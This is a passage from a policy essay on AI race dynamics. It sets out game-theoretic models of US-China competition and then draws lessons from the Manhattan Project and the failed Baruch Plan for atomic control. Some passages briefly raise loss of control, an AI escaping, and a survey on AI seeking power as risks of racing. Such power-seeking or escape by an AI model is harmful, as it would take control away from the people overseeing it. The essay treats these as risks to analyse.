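So far the countries have had only two choices, but a developer can also race with more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and later researchers still use its model as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI turns out well rather than causing a disaster.

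For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.9. The less capable team wins because it took fewer precautions, and it then has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds a successful AI, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability also matters, because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins if teams differ greatly in capability.

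Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of information. With a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

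Danger rises with enmity and with the number of teams. More surprisingly, it also rises with how much the teams know about their own and each other's capability. When every team knows where it stands, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. With full enmity, the leader's safety level falls to the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference, so it takes more care.

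There are exceptions. When enmity is low and teams differ little in capability, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. When teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities differ a lot, adding more teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

American and Chinese developers are probably closest to the right-hand column, because both know from published test scores roughly who is ahead and that the gap is a matter of months. In this model, a small, well-known lead is dangerous. But the model's teams choose their precautions only once and can't make agreements, so we shouldn't conclude from it that the two countries should hide their progress from each other.

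### When rivals can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hiding progress makes restraint harder. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which tends to grow as the gap widens.

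If firms respond only to the present state of the race and not to its history, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and pacing is the only stable outcome when it is high. In between, either can happen. Even if firms don't care about humanity, the prospect of losing their future profits in a disaster can be enough to make them wait.

When pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms, the follower races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival reaches it. So the leader can have a selfish reason to wait even while the follower is still moving. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

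Secrecy weakens this restraint. A firm that can hide a new AI system for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In the older model, knowing about a rival only helps a team decide how many corners to cut. In this one, it also lets a firm respond, so each firm has less to gain by cheating.

Roussel and colleagues find a less encouraging difference between leader and follower. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing means giving safety priority, so the leader can pause and still win. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides did the same thing, and the winner takes everything. With low uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that the leader should pause whatever the follower does if a catastrophe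 would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The follower should join the pause only if it would be more than about 3.6 times as bad. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, because racing may be its only chance to get ahead.

If the sides are level, a joint pause becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Racing together also remains stable until the harm is nearly nine times that value. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. This is correct but incomplete, because over much of the range where a joint pause is stable, each side still has to believe that the other will take part.

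A simpler model from RAND comes to much the same conclusion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare the shared cost of hasty development, c, with what a country can expect to gain by hurrying while the other doesn't:

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A is the value of being first, B is the value of being second, x is the chance that the more careful country still comes first, and c is the cost of the danger that racing creates. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, racing brings an expected gain of 2 before subtracting c. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 2 and a stag hunt if it is more. Chicken doesn't occur under realistic conditions, because c is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country adds no further danger by joining a rival that is already racing.

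Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same feature. In his model a race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally. Each country therefore faces the same harm whether or not it deploys first, so that harm doesn't affect its decision. Tan argues that neither greater danger nor even a serious accident short of total ruin would stop the race.

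The worked example agrees with him when p equals q. Against a racing rival, racing is then worth 3(1 − q) more than slowing down, which is positive however likely catastrophe is. But his result assumes the rival is already racing, so it doesn't establish that a country should race against one that has slowed down. It also assumes that a second racer adds little to the danger. If competition makes both sides cut corners, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, p is larger than q and the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. Root (2026), another RAND researcher, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate along the way could also create conditions for cooperation.

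Abraham and colleagues consider a case in which the countries choose repeatedly whether to race, until general AI arrives. Each can then threaten to race in every later round if the other ever races. The threat works best when general AI is probably many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A side that thinks the next round could be the last has little to fear from later punishment. Rapid automation of AI research would therefore make such cooperation harder, though it would also give both countries more reason to want it.

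Like Roussel and colleagues, the RAND team assumes that both countries see the same risks, and leaves the case where their beliefs differ to future work. This is a serious gap because a difference in beliefs was enough to ruin a joint slowdown in the worked example.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from two assumptions that supporters of a race already hold, rather than from an estimate of the danger. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They conclude that anyone who accepts both assumptions should want to avoid a race.

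Katzke and Futerman begin with the danger that a rival would attack American data centres before the superintelligence project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. They see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, but its huge buildings, heavy electricity use and many staff would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, which implies a close contest with no time to spare for safety.

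If China can steal American AI work, it keeps up and the American lead disappears. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can't steal the work.

A state that gets through this stage then has to control what it has built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the first assumption makes it worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat any army would be extraordinarily dangerous if it escaped. And to give one state a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so fast that others couldn't catch up, which would leave its developers little time to find new ways of controlling it.

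If the developers do keep control, a small group in a company or a government would hold a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, as well as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so a race that the United States entered to protect democracy from China could end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone must get 2 and its restrained rival 0 to fit their description of the game, although their printed table swaps these two numbers. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

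This is a strong argument against people who are certain of the prize and dismiss the danger, but it is less convincing as proof of a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman say that any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer not to build superintelligence. But a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe isn't negligible, and in the worked example a country still does better by racing. Their argument works only if the dangers together outweigh the prize, and they never estimate either one.

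The third danger, the concentration of power, may not deter the people who decide whether to race. A leader who expects to control the AI could want that power, even if concentrating it would be terrible for the country. The argument is also less persuasive to anyone who doubts that a lead in AI could be decisive, because they have less to fear from a race, though they also have less reason to start one.

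Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying so heavily on their opponents' assumptions. The triple risk in their paper's title is being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. At most one country can win, and it might not be the one that began the race. They add hidden cyberattacks to the reasons for war, because an attack could lead a government into a confrontation before it knew its systems were compromised. They also say a race could encourage states to hand nuclear decisions to machines, and they cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

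They consider loss of control the most serious of the three. A race takes time and money away from safety research, makes cooperation on it harder and encourages secrecy. Even if most developers are careful, the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everyone. In the 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043.

Aschenbrenner sees this danger as a reason to race. He argues that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. Their last point depends on who is president, but under any president a closer race leaves the leading country less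 time for safety, and giving up its lead feels most dangerous when that time is most valuable.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a well-informed government would still race. Suppose the United States is 90 per cent sure it can control a superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. Racing then carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20 per cent, so a government that cares only about survival would race. It would hold back if an agreement could bring the chance of China building a superintelligence below 10 per cent.

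Leaders may also accept a danger they fully understand. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the same preference. In the worked example, someone who held that view would give losing to China a value close to −30. A joint slowdown would still be their best outcome if q were above 10 per cent, but they would agree to it only if almost certain that China would comply.

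Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share methods for making AI safe, since no state wants its rival to lose control. This would help if the countries were going to race anyway. In the worked example, cutting q from 15 to 5 per cent and p from 20 to 8 per cent raises the value of an even race from −3.6 to 0.36. But the same cuts turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone becomes safe enough to be tempting. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research has the opposite effect, because a firm that pauses has a shorter wait. Sharing safety methods is probably still worthwhile, but countries can't rely on it to produce a slowdown.

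The two governments may also not be in an all-out race yet. Rendall and colleagues share Kyle Chan's doubts about whether China is racing, and add that the United States doesn't consistently act as though it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one. In a stag hunt, a country that would otherwise hold back will race once it expects its rival to.

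## What the Manhattan Project shows about racing

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a country that raced because it expected its rival to. Historians have since studied both sides' records, so we can compare what the Americans believed about Germany with what Germany was doing. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), calls the episode "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers in the war attempted a bomb. Only the United States finished one before the war ended.

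### How the race began

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worked out in 1933 how a bomb might be possible. If neutrons could split an atom, and the splitting released more neutrons, the result would be a chain reaction that released enormous energy. He kept the idea secret because he feared what Nazi Germany might do with it. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons do split uranium, a process called fission, and published almost at once. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi agreed in New York, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two articles in the spring of 1939, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

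Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939 warning that a bomb might be possible. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official US government account, describes how Alexander Sachs took the matter to Roosevelt that autumn. Roosevelt appointed a small committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs. It achieved little, and the United States spent only $15 million on the bomb over the next three years.

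Britain moved faster. Early in 1940 two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of the rare form of uranium, rather than tons. They recommended starting work even if Britain never meant to attack with the weapon, because they thought the best answer to a German bomb was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". A British committee code-named MAUD took up their idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence persuaded Washington to take the bomb seriously. Americans had feared Germany since 1939, but it took an ally's research to persuade them to start a crash programme.

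General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942. By Ord's figures, the United States spent more than 100 times as much in the next three years as in the previous three, bringing the total to $1.83 billion. That was no more than nine days of American war spending. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people and used 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP. Most of the money went on factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers separated uranium-235 from the more common uranium-238, took 60 per cent of the budget, while scientific work took about 8 per cent.

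### A rival that had stopped

American fear of a German bomb was greatest in mid-1942, just as the project moved from research to production. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran its laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans had any. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) that Compton had no intelligence to support this. Compton assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did and had started earlier. The warning also suited him because he wanted the American work to speed up.

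Germany's Army Ordnance office had already reviewed the country's nuclear research in the winter of 1941–42, decided that it could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian council. The scientists stressed how powerful a bomb would be but didn't promise to deliver one, as Mark Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024). The armaments minister, Albert Speer, supported them generously, but he funded research and not an industrial effort like the American one. Walker considers the German and American programmes comparable until the summer of 1942, but the Germans ended the war without a working reactor.

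This was not restraint, although Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, later claimed that he had tried to organise an international refusal to build atomic bombs when he visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941. Walker rejects the story and thinks Heisenberg was trying to learn about American progress. In 1942 Heisenberg argued that Germany should continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same.

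Germany's decision to give up on the bomb weakens the claim that no power held back once a bomb looked feasible. The Germans knew that a bomb was possible in principle, and Ord points out that they spent more on V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. They gave up on the bomb because they expected it to arrive too late. A government can leave a race for an ordinary reason like this, and its rival may not notice.

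The Allies took a long time to notice this. From late 1943 they had a dedicated mission called Alsos, whose scientists and intelligence officers followed the advancing armies to seize German documents, equipment and physicists. Wellerstein traces how the fear faded:

| Date | What Allied officials believed |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
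| January 1944 | Groves agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but won't treat the question as settled |
| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, tells members of Congress that they are "probably in a race with the enemy" |
| June 1944 | Stimson tells some of the same members about the race in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, concludes that Germany has no bomb and won't have one soon |
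| Spring 1945 | The Allies hold the German scientists and materials, and Groves is finally convinced |

The British could report only that they saw no sign of a German bomb project, and Groves would not relax until every report to the contrary had been explained. His caution was understandable, given what Hitler might have done with a bomb. But a country that demands this much proof has to keep racing until it can inspect its rival's laboratories, which in this case meant conquering Germany.

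The United States spent 51 per cent of the programme's total cost in 1944, the year after British intelligence reached its conclusion. So fear of a rival can keep a project going well after the rival has stopped, although by 1944 fear of Germany was no longer the only motive.

Secrecy helped to prolong the fear, especially among the people doing the work. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. Goudsmit had reached his conclusion more than five months before that day. Ignorance of the enemy's work even led to research on another weapon. In 1943, some leading American scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material, so they began working out how to do the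 same. They dropped the idea when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it.

More openness could have reassured Washington, but it would not necessarily have slowed the race. Ord thinks that if the Germans had known about the American programme in 1942, they would very probably have expanded their own.

### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, to make a deterrent against Hitler. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, the head of his team, James Chadwick, told him in November 1944 that the Germans were not building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist who quit for this reason.

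Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that some of his colleagues were curious to find out whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He believed that most had no moral scruples about the work. Shortly before his death, he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he couldn't try to persuade them because security officers had threatened to arrest him if he explained his reasons. His memory may not be reliable in every detail, since *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that his papers contradict parts of his account. He was also worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

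Rotblat's decision fits the stag hunt, since he wanted his side to build the weapon only if the other side was building one. Einstein felt the same, and said after the war that he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail. The American government behaved more as premise 2 predicts, because it carried on after its rival had stopped, but by then it wanted the bomb for purposes unrelated to Germany.

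The most important of these was the war with Japan. Roosevelt and his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, were already discussing Japan as a target in June 1943. In September 1944, two months before Goudsmit reported, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret note that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". American officials expected a great many people to die in an invasion of Japan, so a weapon that might end the war was worth having even if no one else was close to building it.

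The money already spent also added momentum. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason for dropping a bomb, but it is easy to confuse with a better reason for finishing one. About two-thirds of the money had gone on construction, so once the factories were built, completing the bombs cost much less than starting the project had.

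The role of the Soviet Union is harder to judge. Rotblat remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat published this four decades later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge of the project. This suggests that Groves would have wanted to continue even if Germany had surrendered in 1943, though it doesn't prove that Roosevelt approved the project to counter the Soviets.

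A project that starts as a defence against one rival can therefore acquire new purposes before that rival drops out. The longer the project runs, the less likely it is to stop just because the rival turns out to be less of a threat.

The Americans might have stopped if they had believed that a bomb could set the whole atmosphere on fire. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might, in theory, be hot enough to do so. Compton had just warned that Germany could have bombs within a year, but he later recalled thinking that it was better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending the human race. A large enough shared danger could outweigh even the fear of losing to Hitler. Further calculations soon convinced the group, correctly, that the atmosphere would not ignite, but wartime secrecy prevented any outside review. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists made a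 serious mistake in a similar calculation, and a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted.

### An alliance inside the race

The Manhattan Project was also an alliance. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have finished the bomb during the war without British help. The British explained that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons, which the Americans had not considered in two years of work. The Americans later corrected a British mistake about graphite, a material they used in reactors. The Germans made the same mistake, but nobody corrected it.

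Even so, by early 1943 the Americans had cut back what they told the British, partly because they suspected Britain of wanting to profit from atomic power after the war. Churchill and Roosevelt settled the quarrel in August with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which stated that the work would go faster "if all available British and American brains and resources are pooled". The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefit it would get after the war.

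The United States and Britain pooled only part of their work. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange information freely, but access to the large plants had to be arranged case by case. A British team worked at Los Alamos, while Groves kept British scientists out of Hanford, the site in Washington State that produced plutonium for the second type of bomb. Both governments kept the project secret from the Soviet Union, their wartime ally.

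The alliance barely outlasted the war. In their note of September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials had no authenticated copy of the note, so Stimson asked London for a photocopy. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to share atomic secrets with any foreign country. Most members knew nothing of either agreement with Britain. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

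This history makes an AI alliance between the United States and China look less likely, since even two close allies fighting a common enemy shared only part of their work. It is less relevant to a coordinated slowdown, which doesn't require rivals to hand over their technology. It also suggests that an agreement known only to two leaders may not survive a change of president.

### Attempts to head off the next race

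Bohr, who had escaped from Denmark to join the Allied project, was more worried about the race that would follow the war. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to bring the Soviets into a system of international control. Churchill dismissed the idea when they met in May 1944. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, and Ord believes that Bohr had won him over, but three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note that rejected any disclosure that might lead to international control and insisted on "the utmost secrecy". The two leaders also ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

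Ord points out that Bohr's plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. But Roosevelt and Churchill didn't know how much Stalin had learned, and nobody knows whether he would have accepted controls on the Soviet programme. Bohr's proposal is evidence that informed people saw an alternative to the race before it began, but it doesn't show that the alternative would have worked.

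Scientists in Chicago made a more detailed attempt to prevent an arms race in June 1945. They included Szilard, who had done much to bring about the bomb and was now trying to limit it. Their Franck Report warned that without an international agreement, the race would be under way "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It said other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten. The report recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan.

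Franck and colleagues meant their argument to persuade pessimists about an agreement as well as optimists. If an agreement was possible, bombing Japan without warning would destroy the trust it needed. If no agreement was possible, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for as long as it could, so that its rivals would start late and without knowing that the weapon worked. The second half of the argument was weaker than they realised, because they didn't know about the Soviet spies. Still, they had a point about keeping rivals unsure whether the bomb worked, since Stalin expanded his programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima removed any doubt.

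Franck and colleagues thought a lack of mutual trust was the only obstacle to an agreement. They knew trust alone would not be enough to maintain one, and wanted inspectors at the mines to ration uranium ore or account for every pound. Each country would have to give up some sovereignty to allow this, and any attempt to obstruct the inspectors would count as leaving the agreement.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but one of Stimson's aides lied to keep him from delivering it in person. A panel of four leading project scientists, including Compton and Fermi, concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. On 21 June the committee advising on the bomb's use agreed with the panel, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The United States formally proposed international control only in 1946, with the Baruch Plan. By then the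 United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and the Soviet programme was growing quickly.

### How long the lead lasted

The Soviet Union began receiving British secrets before the United States had committed to building a bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Briggs had kept the report from American scientists, who learned of its findings at about the same time as Soviet officials. In 1943 spies told Moscow that reactors could produce plutonium for a bomb, which Soviet scientists had not discovered themselves. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies delivered about 10,000 typed pages in all.

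Secrecy gave the Soviets a clue. Their physicists guessed as early as 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of well-known researchers were disappearing from scientific journals.

The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck and colleagues had come close with their estimate of three or four years. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) reports that American intelligence, the military and many scientists had settled on 1953 as the earliest likely date. It argues that the government had dismantled much of its successful wartime intelligence effort and then had to guess about the Soviet programme from American and German experience. The Americans had wrongly assumed in 1942 that Germany was at least as fast as they were, and after 1945 they wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union was much slower.

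Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years on its atomic bomb. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four, but a capable and determined rival would have ended it anyway. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was even shorter. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a partial version in 1953 and a true one in 1955.

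The monopoly didn't bring a decisive strategic advantage either. In June 1948, more than a year before the Soviet test, Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the United States answered with an airlift of food and coal. A defender of premise 1 could reply that Washington had only a few dozen bombs and was unwilling to start another world war. But in that case a lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough to build many weapons, and by the time the United States had several hundred bombs, the Soviet Union had begun building its own.

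## Why early plans for international control of the bomb failed

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on conditions that the Soviet Union would not accept. OSTI's *International Control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The plan's failure is the main historical evidence for the view that rivals can't agree to limit a powerful new weapon before both have it.

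Senior Americans had been thinking about international control of the bomb since before Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to a September 1944 memo in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945 Bush drew up a plan in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a version of the plan after finding that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

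### An international owner for the dangerous work

The US government now needed a proposal to put to the commission. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, was their chairman, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was their leading expert on the bomb. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

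The consultants first looked for a good system of inspection, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Producing atomic power and building atomic bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector who found a uranium mine or a reactor would still have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product. They cited an estimate that guarding one uranium separation plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dull work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise a new way of making bomb material.

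Barnard and colleagues instead proposed giving an international Atomic Development Authority exclusive control of the dangerous activities. It would mine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that produce plutonium and do any research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine.

International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a country that opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the ore was for. The consultants called this a "red light". This approach depended on uranium being essential for making atomic energy on a useful scale, and on rich deposits being scarce.

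The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that no country would be left holding all of them if the agreement collapsed. But it wrongly assumed that uranium and plutonium could be "denatured" so that the material would run a power station but couldn't be used in a bomb without major further work. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this is not possible.

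*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said least about how to get from an American monopoly to international ownership. Its chapter on the transition, reproduced by Atomic Archive, said that control of raw materials had to come first and left the order of most later steps to negotiation. According to the report, that order would determine whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. To reassure American readers, it added that the plants would stay in the United States during the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country "in a favorable position", but Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion.

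### What Baruch changed, and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the international authority but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. He also made two changes that mattered more.

One issue was how to punish violations. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council. In his speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

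Acheson thought that Baruch was making too much of the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, so abolishing the veto added very little to their security. Moscow saw abolition as a threat because the United States and its friends had a majority in the UN. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

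Baruch's other change was to specify when the United States would stop making bombs, which Barnard and colleagues had left open. It would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Military advice was similar. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, wrote to Baruch that the country should accept no limit on production until inspection had been "developed, tested, and found effective" (Leahy, in *Department of State Atomic Energy Files*). He also wanted the peace treaties with the defeated countries ratified first.

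Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy all of them within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. His draft did not provide for inspections.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
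|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous work | An international authority, from the mines onward | The same authority, with more room for private mining and refining | Each country |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After the controls are working | Within three months |
| How others detect cheating | Any national mine or plant is a violation | The same, with inspection | No method in the first draft |
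| What happens to a violator | Other countries have time to respond | Swift punishment without a veto | National laws apply, and the Security Council keeps its veto |

Each government proposed an order of steps that put the other at risk if the plan broke down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would by then have surveyed the Soviet Union's uranium while the United States still had all its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had no bombs and no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some.

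Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, its uranium deposits and its scientific progress, both unknown to the Americans, and that Baruch was asking to see them immediately. He asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb and had air bases within a thousand miles of their coast (Wallace 1946, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*). He wanted a treaty with a definite sequence of steps. Truman later asked him to resign.

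### From the summer to the vote

For several months neither side changed its position. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, in the middle of the talks. At the end of the month, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee that Americans had "greatly exaggerated" the importance of inspection. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes Truman's refusal to "throw away our gun" until he was sure the rest of the world could not arm itself.

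In the autumn the Soviet position changed. Skobeltsyn wrote to Moscow on 12 October that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested to Stalin that the Soviet Union propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses their cables. By December Gromyko had also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

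Baruch pressed for a decision by the end of the year without finding out how much access this meant. On 30 December the commission adopted his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement left. But Gromyko had asked that same day to return to his June draft, which banned the bomb first, so the two sides also still disagreed about the order of steps. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, took the ten votes as proof that the proposal had been fair. They were better evidence that the United States had persuaded most of the commission but not the Soviet Union,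 whose agreement it needed.

### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The November offer of inspection is weak evidence against this, since the cables suggest that Stalin and Molotov mainly wanted to look reasonable. Still, having a programme under way doesn't prove that a government would refuse to trade it away. The United States also kept making bombs throughout the talks, and nobody concluded from that alone that its offer was false. The United States never offered to stop production at the start, so we don't know how Stalin would have responded.

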